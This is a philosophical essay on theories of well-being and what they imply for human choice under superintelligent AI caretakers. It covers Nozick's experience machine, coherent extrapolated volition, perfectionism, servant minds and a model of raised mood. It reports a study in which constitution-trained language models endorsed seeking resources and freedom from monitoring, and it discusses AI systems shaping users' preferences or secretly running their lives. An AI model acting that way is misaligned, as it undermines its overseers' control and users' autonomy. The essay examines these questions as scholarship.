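This version compares two equally pleasant lives, as *Hedonism* recommends, so a hedonist can't reply that the machine's extra pleasure makes up for what people lose. The first two premises are hard to deny, so a hedonist would do better to dispute the third.

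Hedonists have suggested that we accept premise 3 because of status quo bias. People tend to prefer whatever they already have, and surveys that tell participants they are already in the machine lend this some support. But the bias would explain a reluctance to switch, and premise 3 doesn't involve switching. *Hedonism* describes a businessman who feels wonderful about his life only because he doesn't know that his colleagues think him incompetent, his wife is unfaithful and his children do not respect him. Most people think he is worse off than a man with the same feelings and a loyal family, and status quo bias doesn't explain this judgment because neither life is their own.

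The businessman's happiness need not be fragile. He could be an astronaut on a one-way mission, already out of contact with Earth, so no bad news can reach him.

A better reply explains the intuition in a way that fits hedonism. Pleasure comes most easily to people who are pursuing something else. A chess player who keeps checking how much fun she is having can't lose herself in the game. People who believe that chess, friendship or science is valuable in itself therefore tend to enjoy life more, so hedonists should expect most of us to believe it and even be glad that we do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the strongest approach open to hedonists, and warns against dismissing their view after a quick look at the machine. The reply weakens the intuitive support for premise 3, since we might well find the premise plausible even if it were false. But it does not show that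 the premise is false, and the argument from experience is too close to hedonism to settle the matter.

Even if Nozick's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that choice is part of well-being. It might succeed because pleasures based on false beliefs are worth less, as some revised forms of hedonism allow, or because achievement or real relationships matter in themselves. The encyclopedia notes that many opponents of hedonism would still refuse to plug in if the machine were redesigned to let users make genuine choices in a shared virtual world. People under AI caretakers might have real friends and true beliefs, including about who is in charge, so the thought experiment shows nothing directly about what they have lost. It also doesn't count against Pearce's raised gradients, where very happy beings could still write real novels.

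### Desire theories

Desire theories easily explain what is wrong with the machine. A woman who wants to write a great novel doesn't want merely to believe that she has written one, so the machine leaves her desire unfulfilled. Similarly, the widower presumably wanted his son to be honest with him, so the lie made his life worse in that respect even though he never found out. These theories also appeal to economists, who can infer what people want from what they choose, whereas pleasure is hard to compare between people.

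A superintelligence that followed a desire theory would give people what they want. Most people want to make at least some decisions for themselves, so they would still be able to make those decisions. But satisfying a present desire isn't always good for the person who has it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a boy who, furious that his mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub, holds a gun to his head and wants to pull the trigger. Desire theorists therefore usually consider how well a person's desires are satisfied over a whole life.

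Adding up satisfied desires over a life creates another problem, which Parfit illustrated with a drug. The drug gives no pleasure but causes an intense craving for it every morning, and it is free and always available. Someone who takes it satisfies another strong desire each day, yet it seems to do her no good. A superintelligence could similarly give everybody cravings that take almost no resources to satisfy. Desire theorists can avoid this problem by giving priority to what people want for their lives as a whole, such as not being an addict.

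Those larger desires may also depend on what people have been allowed to want. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the philosopher Jon Elster called such desires adaptive preferences, like those of the fox in the fable who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. A person's desires change without her noticing to fit what she can get, whereas a Stoic deliberately trains herself to want less. Amartya Sen argued that people in lasting poverty or subjection may learn to take pleasure in small mercies, so that neither their pleasure nor their satisfied desires reveal how deprived they are. Martha Nussbaum described Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln in Kerala, India. The women there earned less than the men and never moved up to better-paid work, but Jayamma did not regard this as an injustice.

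Outsiders should be careful with this idea. A woman who stops wanting a promotion that nobody will give her may be coping sensibly, and an official who ignores what she says she wants takes one more decision away from her. The label describes something about how a desire arose, but nobody can tell from it what she would have wanted otherwise.

A superintelligence might directly change what people want, whereas a kiln owner can only limit what his workers get. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that if alignment means only satisfying the preferences people express, nobody can tell a system that respects people's agency from one that shapes what they come to want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) shows that developers who assume preferences are fixed may unintentionally reward a system for influencing its users. It compares eight definitions of alignment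 that allow for changing preferences and finds that each either permits undesirable influence or makes the system too cautious.

Instead of changing people, a superintelligence could create new beings that are easy to please. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that language agents, which combine a language model with stored goals, memories and plans, may already have desires and well-being even if they are not conscious. If so, a superintelligence that aims to satisfy desires could fill the world with software whose few desires are always satisfied, even if Pearce is right that digital computers cannot feel. According to the EA Forum essay, preference utilitarians, who want to maximise satisfied preferences, would face much the same difficulty as those who want to maximise pleasure.

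### Idealised desires and coherent extrapolated volition

One remedy is to count only the desires people would have if they were fully informed. The encyclopedia's example is an orphan raised in a monastery who chooses to remain a monk rather than become a cook or a gardener, because he has no idea what those lives are like. If he would prefer gardening once he understood it, his present choice is poor evidence of what is good for him. But even informed people can want strange things. John Rawls imagined a brilliant mathematician who knows all her options and wants above all to count blades of grass. Some philosophers accept that this would be the best life for her.

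Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied the idea to superintelligence. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A helper who gives him box A follows his decision but ignores what Yudkowsky calls his volition. Humanity's coherent extrapolated volition is what we would want if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. The machine would act where these wishes agree. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains that the machine should protect people from a paperclip maximiser, since nearly everyone would want that, but let them choose their own pizza toppings.

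Yudkowsky presents this as a way for a superintelligence to find out what to do, not as a theory of well-being. He wants to avoid the world of *With Folded Hands*, a story in which robots protect people from pain and distress without regard for their liberty. Since people wish for freedom, he expects the extrapolation to include it. He also thinks that between friends, Fred's considered refusal should settle the matter. But in the extrapolation, Fred's present decision is only one consideration, and it may be overruled if a wiser future Fred, who has never existed, would predictably be horrified by it.

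On a desire theory, it's doubtful that giving Fred what he would want if he were better informed would benefit him. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a desire that I would have if I were better informed is not one that I have, so fulfilling it satisfies nobody. The diamond doesn't raise this problem, because Fred already wants it. But if an idealised humanity would choose uniform bliss and people today do not want it, a superintelligence that imposed bliss on them would need some other reason to think it good for them.

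Programmers would also have to specify what idealising involves, including what it means to know more or to be the person one wishes to be. Yudkowsky accepts that different specifications might lead to different final answers, each the best by its own standard. He considers appointing a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the predicted outcome. Without one, nobody alive would check the result. But an American of 1800 might have rejected the America of 2000 partly because of its interracial marriages, and a judge from our own time could make similar mistakes.

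Combining everyone's wishes is just as delicate. Arbital refers to Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which a small group that cares intensely about one issue can spend most of its influence there. In the model's original form, bargaining starts from a lottery that might make any participant dictator. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with spotting a flaw in this. Suppose that 1% of people want to create hell for everyone else, and that heaven is worth 1 and hell −100. The lottery is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01 to everyone else. They would give up almost anything to avoid it, so the 1% could demand the whole future. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who might miss such a flaw, possibly including himself, is not reliably smart enough to carry out his proposal. According to Arbital, the proposal is far too difficult for a first superintelligence in any case.

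### Authentic happiness

In *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996), the philosopher L. W. Sumner argued that people are well off when they are authentically happy. By happiness he meant being satisfied with one's life, in both feeling and judgement. Happiness is authentic if it is informed, so that learning the truth would not undo it, and autonomous, so that the values behind it are the person's own and do not result from manipulation or indoctrination.

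On Sumner's theory, whether the widower was well off depends on how he would react to the truth. His satisfaction counts in full if he would laugh and say that he loves the flat anyway, but not if he would feel that his last years had been a sham. A superintelligence guided by this theory could not make people better off by deceiving them or by rewriting their values to suit its plans.

Even so, Sumner's theory protects less choice than its name suggests. Satisfaction counts toward well-being only if it is autonomous, but autonomy adds nothing to a life by itself. A woman who understands that AI systems make all the important decisions, and approves of this for reasons of her own, can still be very well off. She would be worse off if she governed her own life and was dissatisfied with it.

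The theory also has trouble with people who grow up under the system. All children get their values from somewhere, so Sumner needs a way to tell education from conditioning when the teacher is far cleverer than any parent. A working paper from the Happier Lives Institute argues that life satisfaction theories are indistinguishable from desire theories that count only desires about one's life as a whole. If that's right, Sumner's view is a desire theory with safeguards, and it faces the same questions about how people acquired their desires.

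### Objective lists

Objective list theorists think that the other theories reverse the order of explanation. On their view, we want to write a good novel because we think it is worth writing, and our wanting to write it doesn't give it that worth. Their view also explains why Jayamma's acceptance of her wages did not make them fair, and why the businessman is missing something. The usual objection is that it is élitist to tell people what is good for them when they neither want nor enjoy it. Some philosophers answer that an item on the list, such as knowledge, is good for a person only when that person also enjoys or wants it.

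If a list includes autonomy, the widower's son harmed him by taking some of it away. But autonomy is only one item, and the widower's life may have been better overall for the lie if it gave him years of company and the chance to know his grandchildren. A superintelligence that maximised total well-being could trade autonomy away in the same way, depending on how much weight its designers gave each item.

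Leaving an item off the list would be worse. Yudkowsky argues that human psychology contains hundreds of drives, so a machine given a list of ten principles would ignore everything else that people care about. If liberty were missing, the machine might protect everyone from harm even if that meant restricting their liberty. *Positive Alignment* (2026) does not pick one theory of well-being. It suggests that AI should support a virtuous cycle, in which virtue helps people reach meaningful goals, and reaching them brings satisfaction and happiness. This advice is reasonable as long as these goods increase together, but it gives no guidance on a superintelligence that could make people happier by deciding for them.

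However, welfarists do not have to maximise total well-being. They can hold that people have a right to decide certain things because well-being depends on it, and require a superintelligence to respect that right even when violating it would do more good. According to the encyclopedia, philosophers disagree about how much of this is compatible with welfarism.

### A pill for the joy of discovery

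Yudkowsky's essay *Not for the Sake of Happiness (Alone)* puts Nozick's question to people who may build such a machine. The futurist Greg Stock told him that pills would soon simulate the joy of scientific discovery so well that real research could not compete. Yudkowsky said he would make sure never to take them. He accepts that happiness is one reason to do science, but argues that it would have to be the only reason for all value to reduce to happiness. When he takes a painkiller to finish writing a post, he values both the relief and the post. He thinks a discovery has its full value only when someone really makes it and enjoys it.

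Yudkowsky then turns from his own life to the future of humanity. In deciding where to steer it, he would consider whether people reached their situation by their own efforts, and he would count a hidden "puppet master" against an outcome even if nobody ever noticed it. Pearce's argument from distress could not provide this protection against unnoticed control. But Yudkowsky supports his view mainly by reporting what he values, so a hedonist can explain it away as she does the refusal to enter Nozick's machine. He also doesn't make clear whether the puppet master makes life worse for the people it manipulates, which is all that would matter to a welfarist, or makes history worse in some other way.

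A welfarist can think that losing the ability to choose makes people's lives worse. If a superintelligence treated all of us as the son treated the widower, a desire theorist could object that we wanted to decide for ourselves, and Sumner could object that we would not be content if we knew the truth. An objective list theorist could count the loss of autonomy as a harm even if we had never wanted autonomy. A hedonist could object only if the arrangement made somebody feel worse, and a superintelligence able to run our lives in secret could probably prevent that.

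## Perfectionist views: when the exercise of choice is itself part of the good

A perfectionist can object to a secretly managed world even if everyone in it feels well, gets what they want and would not mind learning the truth. Perfectionists value the use of reason for its own sake, and many value self-direction that way too. The philosopher Thomas Hurka, who has done much to revive the view, finds it in Plato and Aristotle and later in Marx and Nietzsche. He notes in *Perfectionism* (2021) that perfectionists' attitudes to freedom depend largely on which states they treat as good. A perfectionist who valued only knowledge, for example, might let a superintelligence make every decision if it taught people well.

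### Good for you, or simply good

Perfectionists disagree about whether excellence benefits the person who has it. Suppose a woman spends years mastering the cello without much enjoying it. Some perfectionists think her mastery makes her life go better for her. This is a theory of well-being, much like an objective list theory, and a welfarist can accept it. Others think her mastery makes her life a better one without necessarily benefiting her. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2007) bases its general definition on excellence instead of well-being, because an excellent life may require sacrificing one's own well-being for others. According to PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, Hurka offers a theory of the objectively good life, whereas Richard Kraut has developed perfectionism as a theory of well-being.

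In *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'*, Hurka (2020) argues that ethics doesn't need a separate idea of what is good for someone. A hedonist might say that we ought to promote what is good, that only what is good for individuals is good, and that only pleasure is good for individuals. She could instead say that we ought to promote what is good and that only pleasure is good, and her advice would be the same. Stephen Darwall tries to give the idea content by defining a person's good as what you would have reason to want for her if you cared about her for her own sake. Hurka suspects this definition is circular, since caring about someone may just be wanting what is in some sense good for her.

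A superintelligence that thought excellence good for people would still be trying to benefit them, but one that thought excellence good whether or not it benefits anyone might prefer a thousand tormented mathematicians to a thousand contented gardeners, even if every mathematician would gladly swap. It might also rate its own theorems above ours. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a perfectionist who only maximises could in principle sacrifice people with little potential for achievement to those with a great deal. Humans differ only modestly in potential, but a superintelligence could claim far more than all of us together. *Consequentialist Perfectionism* (Haji 2010) states Hurka's principle as promoting the greatest development of the nature of all humans, which leaves machines out. Perfectionist views that simply list valuable achievements have no such built-in limit.

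### Hurka on achievement

In his 1993 book *Perfectionism*, Hurka identifies human nature with the properties essential to us as living things. These include some physical capacities, but the important ones are theoretical reason, which we use to understand the world, and practical reason, which we use to change it. In *Games and the Good*, a pair of papers by Hurka and John Tasioulas, Hurka describes knowledge and achievement as two sides of a rational connection to reality. Someone in Nozick's experience machine has neither, because her beliefs about her surroundings are false and she achieves none of her goals.

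Hurka measures achievement with a deliberately artificial model. Each goal a person achieves without relying on luck is worth 1 unit, plus 1 for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Suppose a woman stages an opera. She has to assemble an orchestra and build a set, and each requires two smaller tasks. The four small tasks are worth 1 unit each, the orchestra and the set 3 each, and the opera 7, for a total of 17. Seven unrelated goals would be worth only 7. If she instead asks an AI system for an opera and it does everything else, she achieves at most one goal, worth 1 unit, even if the performance is better.

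The model explains why it is bad for machines to do everything for us, but so far it gives no weight to choosing. A conscript, for example, could carry out a difficult and intricate plan that he had no part in making. Hurka filled this gap in *Why Value Autonomy?* (1987), arguing that someone who chooses among many options determines more about the world than someone who has only one. If the widower picks one of five flats, he determines both that he lives there and that he does not live in the other four, whereas if the town has only one suitable flat, he rejects nothing by moving in. On this view, choice is valuable for the same reason as achievement, because both are ways of making a difference.

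### Raz and Danaher on what freedom adds

Raz thinks the options have to be worth choosing. He imagines a man who will spend his life trapped in a pit with enough to eat. The man can decide whether to eat now or later and whether to scratch his left ear, but he can't decide anything that matters. Good care could leave people very comfortable but in a similar position, with many small options and few large ones.

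According to *The Unorthodox Liberalism of Joseph Raz* (2009), Raz treats autonomy as an intrinsic human good, but one that is valuable only when people use it to pursue moral ends. He thinks a man who freely decides to become a torturer gains nothing from having chosen freely, and has a worse life than if someone had forced him. *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy* considers this too strong and argues, as Wall does, that bad options can matter to the value of autonomy. For example, a wife who could easily have an affair but doesn't seems to have done something she could not have done alone on a desert island.

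Raz also ties the value of autonomy to the kind of society people live in. He argues that in a society that expects people to choose their own careers and spouses, nobody can flourish without being able to choose well. But he allows that people elsewhere have lived good lives without such choices. If a superintelligence rebuilt society so that nobody needed to choose a career or a spouse, Raz's main reason for valuing autonomy might gradually stop applying, though his objection to subjecting people to another's will would remain.

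The philosopher Michael Hauskeller argued that making people moral by technical means would destroy something precious. His example was Alex, the young thug in *A Clockwork Orange* whom doctors condition to feel sick at the thought of violence. In a 2018 paper, the philosopher John Danaher replied that moral freedom, the freedom to do right or wrong, is probably not good in itself, but that it makes good deeds better and bad deeds worse.

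Suppose, for illustration, that people have 100 occasions to be kind or cruel, and that a forced kindness is worth 1, a free kindness 2, and a free cruelty −2. A superintelligence that forces everyone to be kind produces 100 units of value. If it leaves people free and they are kind on *k* occasions, the total is 2*k* − 2(100 − *k*), or 4*k* − 200. Freedom produces more value only if people are kind more than 75 times in 100. On Danaher's view, whether we should stay free therefore depends on how we behave, unless we value freedom for some other reason. He also doubts that moral enhancement must remove freedom, since people whose sympathies have become stronger can still act against them.

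### *Brave New World* and Pearce's reply

An essay in The New Atlantis remarks that people worried about biotechnology invoke the title of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) almost by reflex. In the novel, a World State grows human embryos in bottles and sorts them into castes. It gives embryos of the lowest castes too little oxygen in order to stunt their minds, and it plays recordings to sleeping children to teach them to be glad of their caste. Adults who feel low take soma, a pleasant drug. When Mustapha Mond, one of the Controllers who run the world, explains to an outsider called John that humanity has given up serious art and most of its science for this stability, John replies that he claims the right to be unhappy.

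On Hurka's account, nearly everything about this society is bad. The state suppresses research, gives people few difficult things to achieve, and damages some of them before birth so that they can achieve even less. Raz can add that all the citizens lack independence, because the state has chosen their desires to suit its plans. Mond is an exception. As a young physicist he did forbidden research, and the authorities let him choose between exile on an island, where he could have continued it, and training as a Controller. He gave up science knowingly, for a reason he can still explain, so he is one of the few people in the novel whom Raz could call autonomous.

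Pearce answered Huxley in the 2000 essay *Brave New World?*, later reprinted in *Can Biotechnology Abolish Suffering?* (Pearce, 2017). In the section *Gene-Splicers Versus Glue-Sniffers*, he complains that people confuse any plan to abolish suffering with Huxley's soma or with wireheading, though he proposes raised gradients of well-being instead. He also points out that the World State doesn't make its citizens happy. Bernard, one of the main characters, is chronically discontented, and his friend Helmholtz is frustrated because he feels capable of writing something better than propaganda.

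In *Philistine*, a section of the essay, Pearce questions Huxley's assumption that great art requires unhappiness. As in his HedWeb replies, he expects happiness to make people more active, and he cites the fast pace of life among mildly manic people. A perfectionist can agree with all this. Hurka would not object to Helmholtz living at +90 if he wrote superb novels. The World State is a bad society mainly because it makes people stupid and dependent, which Pearce does not propose to do.

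Pearce is less convincing when he says that art's greatness depends on how it resonates with an audience. If so, a superintelligence that could alter the audience could make anything great, including the propaganda that Helmholtz despises. Perfectionists avoid this result because they value the skill and judgement that go into the work. Pearce also calls insufficient bliss a global illness that demands an eradication programme. That language suits an infection better than a temperament, and it again raises the question of who may refuse treatment. In *Things Go Wrong*, he dismisses the idea that engineered universal bliss is inherently wrong, saying that it rests on obscure metaphysics and questionable ethics. Neither Hurka nor Raz needs that idea, since both can object to how people become happy and what they can no longer do.

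### Why these capacities?

Perfectionists who appeal to human nature have to explain why developing our capacity to reason makes a life better when developing our capacity to deceive or hold grudges does not. Hurka answers that reason belongs to the human essence and the other capacities don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes doubts that any account of human nature can both give plausible results and explain them. Defenders of the approach also disagree about what the essence is. Gilabert, in *Perfectionism and Dignity*, contrasts Hurka's essential properties with the deliberating moral agency that T. H. Green emphasised and the nearly universal and inevitable capacities that George Sher prefers. Gilabert starts from valuable capacities that not every human need share. This avoids arguments about our essence, but he then has to say what makes these capacities valuable.

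Genetic engineering complicates the appeal to human nature. If Pearce's descendants have a different nature, a perfectionist must decide whether they should perfect it or mourn the one their ancestors gave up. Frischmann and Selinger, in *Why a Commitment to Pluralism Should Limit How Humanity Is Re-Engineered*, avoid relying on biology by treating humanity as a set of ideals that generations create and pass on. They argue that fully predictable and programmable people would still belong to our species but would have lost much of what matters about being human. They also accept that shared ideals change over time. If a superintelligence gradually taught people to admire obedience, their grandchildren might sincerely see no loss, and Frischmann and Selinger would have to criticise them by an earlier generation's standards.

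Perfectionists can answer that every theory of the good rests on some claim that it can't justify further. A hedonist, for example, can't derive the goodness of pleasure from anything deeper. If they are right, perfectionism is no worse off than its rivals here, but that is not a reason to accept it.

### Beings that lack these capacities

A newborn cannot reason, and some people with severe mental disabilities never will, so their lives would have little value if value lay only in developed reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an extreme version of perfectionism, associated with Nietzsche, that gives weight only to a few great individuals. A milder version counts everyone's development but gives more weight to greater excellence. A third gives equal weight to equal gains, so helping one person improve from 9 to 10 counts as much as helping another improve from 99 to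 100. Even on this third version, a superintelligence would direct its effort wherever people improved fastest, which might seldom be among those who find improvement hardest.

Most perfectionists can avoid this problem by accepting other moral principles as well. As Rawls observed, a duty to promote excellence can be one part of a morality that also requires us to relieve pain and treat people fairly. Such a perfectionist has good reason to support a gene drive that spares rabbits pain, even though rabbits have no rational capacities to develop.

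Lions are a harder case, because if a good life for an animal consists in exercising its species' characteristic capacities, a lion that no longer hunts has a worse life. A perfectionist who accepts this has a reason to oppose Pearce's plans for predators, but she must weigh it against the terror of the gazelles that lions hunt.

### Forcing people to be excellent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that nobody can compel another person to develop all her capacities or to take part in a real friendship, because these goods require self-direction. A superintelligence therefore could not make a gifted but lazy pianist flourish by locking her in a room with a piano. It could only provide favourable conditions, such as a good teacher and free evenings. Raz holds that a coerced achievement loses its value, so a government that forces people into worthwhile lives defeats its own purpose,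 but he accepts that it may subsidise concerts.

This reply seems too hasty about the pianist, who might play wonderfully after ten years in the room. Under Hurka's model, he would have achieved thousands of difficult goals. Coercion removes the value of achievement only if self-direction is part of that value, as Raz believes, or if the coercion does more harm than good.

Raz is also less opposed to removing options than this suggests. He thinks bad options add nothing to valuable autonomy, so he has no objection in principle to eliminating them. He objects to coercion as a method, partly because it subjects one person to another's will, and partly because prison takes away good options along with bad ones and there is no practical way to remove only the bad ones. A superintelligence might find a way, for example by making a single kind of fraud impossible and leaving everything else in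 a swindler's life as it was. Raz's only remaining objection would then be about subjection, which is a strong objection if the superintelligence answers to nobody and a weak one if people have authorised it.

*Positive Alignment*, several of whose authors work at AI companies, makes authorisation central, distinguishing guidance that users consent to from goals that somebody else sets for them. A man who asks a system to nag him until he has practised the piano is using it to pursue his own aims. If the system decides unasked that he ought to be a pianist and slowly makes him want to be one, he is no more independent than a citizen of the World State, even though no force is involved.

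### What is left to achieve

Forcing people to be excellent would be pointless if machines did everything better. Bernard Suits considered this situation in *The Grasshopper* (1978) by imagining a utopia where people can instantly have whatever they want. He argued that they would spend their time playing games, which he defined as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer could carry the ball to the hole, but she chooses to use clubs because otherwise she wouldn't be playing golf. One of Suits's utopians could summon houses by telepathy, but he builds them by carpentry because it takes more skill.

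Hurka doesn't accept that games are the highest good, but his theory explains how they can be valuable when their goals are trivial. A ball in a hole is worth nothing, so the value must lie in the difficulty of getting it there. He denies, or is at least willing to deny, that difficulty improves evil projects such as genocide. In a New Statesman essay (2019), he adds that curing a disease is admirable both because the cure is good and because finding it is hard. When a machine can cure any disease at once, people can still take on the difficulty, perhaps by solving old medical puzzles for sport, but they can no longer save anyone by doing so.

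Nick Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about life in a "solved world", where technology can do anything useful that people might do. He distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people no longer need to work, from deep redundancy, in which leisure and family life also lose much of their practical point. A mother might know that a robot would bring up her son more skilfully, and that a pill would keep her as fit as her daily swim does. Bostrom thinks a good deal could survive even this. People could feel enormous pleasure, have richer experiences, and do things for their own sake. They could give themselves artificial purposes, as people do when they play games. They would also still have purposes that come from their ties to one another, as when a daughter wants her father, rather than a better speaker, to speak at her wedding.

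Yudkowsky's fun theory, a series of essays from 2008 and 2009, asks what would make a long future worth living. He argues that life, like a video game, should not always be made easier, and that we should replace dull work with better challenges instead of abolishing challenge. He criticises Iain M. Banks's Culture novels, in which humans live pleasantly among vastly superior artificial Minds, because the humans are no longer the main characters in their own story. He proposes that a superintelligence improve the rules of the world and then let people direct their own lives within them. For instance, it might make all accidents survivable but leave people to rescue one another.

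Bostrom mostly describes what could still be good after machines have made us redundant, whereas Yudkowsky wants a superintelligence to hold back so that we don't become redundant. But if it holds back when it could lift everyone off the mountain, the rescuers may feel that they are taking part in a staged exercise. Chess players have carried on happily since computers began to beat them, but chess, unlike rescue, never had a practical purpose to lose.

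Superintelligence may threaten the value of choosing less than the value of achieving. Wall uses Nozick's idea that objectively valuable ways of life often have no single correct ranking, so people express their individuality in how they combine them. If a life devoted to music and a life devoted to one's family are both good and neither is better, there is no right answer for a superintelligence to find. It could still choose for someone, but its greater intelligence gives it no special claim to do so. This argument applies to choices between good lives, but not to the choice of a medical treatment, where the machine may know better.

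Hurka and Raz would judge life under good AI caretakers differently. People in their care could climb mountains, prove theorems and play superb chess, and all of these would count as achievements on Hurka's account. But people would still have no say in how their society was run or, perhaps, in which career they trained for. Raz would count that as a serious loss, whatever they achieved.

### Minds designed to enjoy serving

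The lowest castes in *Brave New World* enjoy their work because somebody damaged and conditioned them. A designer could create a mind from scratch that loved serving, without damaging anyone. Steve Petersen argues in *Designing People to Serve* (2012) that this could be permissible. He imagines a Person-o-Matic, a machine that can make a person with whatever desires its user chooses, such as a passion for doing laundry. Creating such a person doesn't take her away from a better life, because she didn't exist before. She didn't choose her basic desires, but neither did we, since evolution gave us ours. If she can reflect on her love of laundry and still endorse it, Petersen sees no reason to call her less autonomous than a human who loves gardening.

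In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza describe a conscious probe designed to fly into the Sun and to be delighted to die there for a modest scientific gain. They object that the probe, though delighted, has been made to undervalue itself. They argue that if a machine deserves the same moral consideration as a human, its designers should give it a proper sense of its own worth and the freedom to explore other values and perhaps adopt them.

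Petersen can accept part of this, since he too wants the servant to be able to reflect. But reflection protects her only if it could lead her to a different conclusion. A designer who wanted a reliable servant would have good reason to prevent that, whereas evolution did not shape us to keep us in a particular job. Raz's condition of independence explains this difference well. Hurka's theory is less definite. It implies that a brilliant mind that only folds sheets is wasted, but that a servant who ran a hospital superbly might achieve more than most free people.

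An experiment suggests that the choice may also have consequences for safety. In *A Virtuous AI Is an Existential Risk*, Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) trained language models on different constitutions, written principles that a model uses to criticise and revise its answers. The Virtuous constitution encouraged autonomy, self-worth and the pursuit of excellence. The Subordinate one drew on Aristotle's account of the natural slave and taught obedience to humans. With more training, the Virtuous models more often endorsed and displayed behaviour that would be dangerous in a very powerful system, such as seeking resources or freedom from monitoring. The Subordinate models did so least, but they were the most willing to help users with harmful requests, including those about weapons and misinformation.

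The experiment used one small model, with checks on two larger ones. It tested how models behave, so it can't show whether they have interests. Del Pinal and colleagues also assume a broadly Aristotelian view of flourishing. On a hedonist's view, a contented servant would already be doing well, and the conflict they describe between safety and the machine's own good might disappear.

Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, considers a mind that could not be contented at all. He calls her Artemis. She reflects on her reasons, forms accurate judgements about what is worth doing, acts on them, and has no history of manipulation. Mogensen argues that she could be autonomous without having any well-being:

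1. Only a being capable of affective states, such as emotions, moods and pains, can have a life that goes well or badly for it.
2. Artemis meets conditions sufficient for autonomy, and none of them requires affective states.
3. So a being can be autonomous even if its life cannot go well or badly for it.

Mogensen supports the first premise by claiming that what is good for someone must resonate with her. A lawyer may sincerely believe that life in a small town would be best for him, but if every visit leaves him glum and listless, Mogensen thinks the lawyer is mistaken. Defenders of some objective-list theories will disagree, and so will philosophers who think that desires without feeling are enough for well-being, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest in their argument about language agents.

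One objection to the second premise is that nothing could move Artemis to act if she felt nothing. Mogensen answers with Warren Quinn's example of a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off, though he neither enjoys it nor sees any good in it. The man has a kind of desire, but it doesn't make his behaviour sensible. He might be missing a feeling, or he might be missing a belief that the result is worthwhile, which Artemis can have.

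Mogensen concludes that such a being could still have moral standing. He borrows Quinn's distinction between a morality of humanity, which concerns how well others fare, and a morality of respect, which concerns their authority to run their own lives. We could wrong Artemis by forcing her to serve us, even though we could not make her worse off. If he is right, whether a machine enjoys its work may be the wrong test of whether we are treating it well, at least for some machines. Welfarists would find no well-being in Artemis to consider, and a superintelligence that cared only about well-being could use or delete her without hesitation.

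### The four futures compared

The ratings below apply to people's lives once each future exists, however it came about, and are based on the assumption that raised gradients leave judgement intact. The objective list used here contains the five items Hooker defends in *The Elements of Well-Being*: pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy.

| Theory | Uniform bliss | Raised gradients | Good care | Assisted self-government |
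|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | Excellent: every moment contains as much pleasure as possible. | Very good: everyone is always happy, though less than they could be. | Mixed: comfort does not stop moods from returning to their old set-points. | Mixed: people still suffer, and deciding helps only if it makes them feel better. |
| Desire theory | Unclear: the inhabitants may want only more of the same, or nothing at all. | Good: people can still form ambitions and fulfil them. | Mixed: the systems supply most of what people want except control. | Good: people get more of what they want, including a say. |
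| Authentic happiness | Poor: beings that never assess their lives cannot be satisfied with them in Sumner's sense. | Very good: people are satisfied, provided that their values are their own. | Mixed: satisfaction counts fully only for those who understand the arrangement and freely approve of it. | Good: people can form their own values, though some will be dissatisfied. |
| Objective list | Poor: it provides pleasure and probably nothing else on the list. | Very good: all five goods are available, with far more pleasure than today. | Mixed: friendship and knowledge remain, but autonomy has largely gone. | Good: all five goods are available, along with ordinary pain. |
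| Perfectionism | Very poor: nobody reasons or acts. | Very good: people can use all their capacities at any level of mood. | Poor: people can excel at games but not at governing their own lives. | Very good: people use their judgement on questions that matter. |

All five theories rate raised gradients above good care. Hedonists prefer them because people feel better, and perfectionists because people decide more. Good care may still be the easiest of the four to drift into, since each step towards it can be convenient. The theories disagree most about uniform bliss, which hedonists rank highest and perfectionists lowest.

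## Formal models: what maximising a measure of well-being does to choice

A superintelligence could act on hedonism or perfectionism only after somebody turned the theory into a quantity that a machine can calculate and increase. Seemingly minor details of that quantity can decide whether people keep any say over their lives. Small mathematical models help to show how. They establish what follows from their assumptions, but not whether anyone will build a machine that fits them. Today's AI systems do not maximise a single written formula, and nobody knows whether a superintelligence would.

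### Raising the scale of mood

Pearce wants to move human mood from a range of −10 to +10 up to a range of +70 to +100. The simplest formula that does this is

r′ = 1.5r + 85

where r is a mood on the old scale and r′ is the same mood after engineering. It turns −10 into +70, 0 into +85 and +10 into +100. Whatever felt better before still feels better, so someone who always picks the more pleasant of two evenings will pick the same one, as Pearce says.

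Most choices involving gambles also stay the same. Suppose people add up the mood they expect over the years ahead. Ten years at +2 come to 20, while an even gamble between ten years at −10 and ten years at +10 averages 0. On the new scale the figures are 880 and 850, so they would still choose the sure option.

The result changes once death is a possible outcome. Suppose a woman can either have ten more years at 0 or undergo an operation that is equally likely to give her ten years at +10 or kill her at once. On the old scale, the ten sure years are worth 0 and the operation is worth 50, so she should have it. On the new scale, the sure years are worth 850 and the operation 500, so she should refuse. Death counts as 0 on both scales, and she gets the extra 85 points only for years when she is alive. Before the change, any chance of survival would have justified the operation, but now the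 chance has to exceed 85%.

She is not making a mistake, since she has more to lose. But an engineer could not truthfully promise to raise her mood without changing her preferences. She would also see other choices that trade length of life against quality differently, including mountaineering and military service. The same shift affects a planner who adds up mood across a population. A new person whose life would have averaged 0 before the shift now adds 85 points a year to the total instead of nothing.

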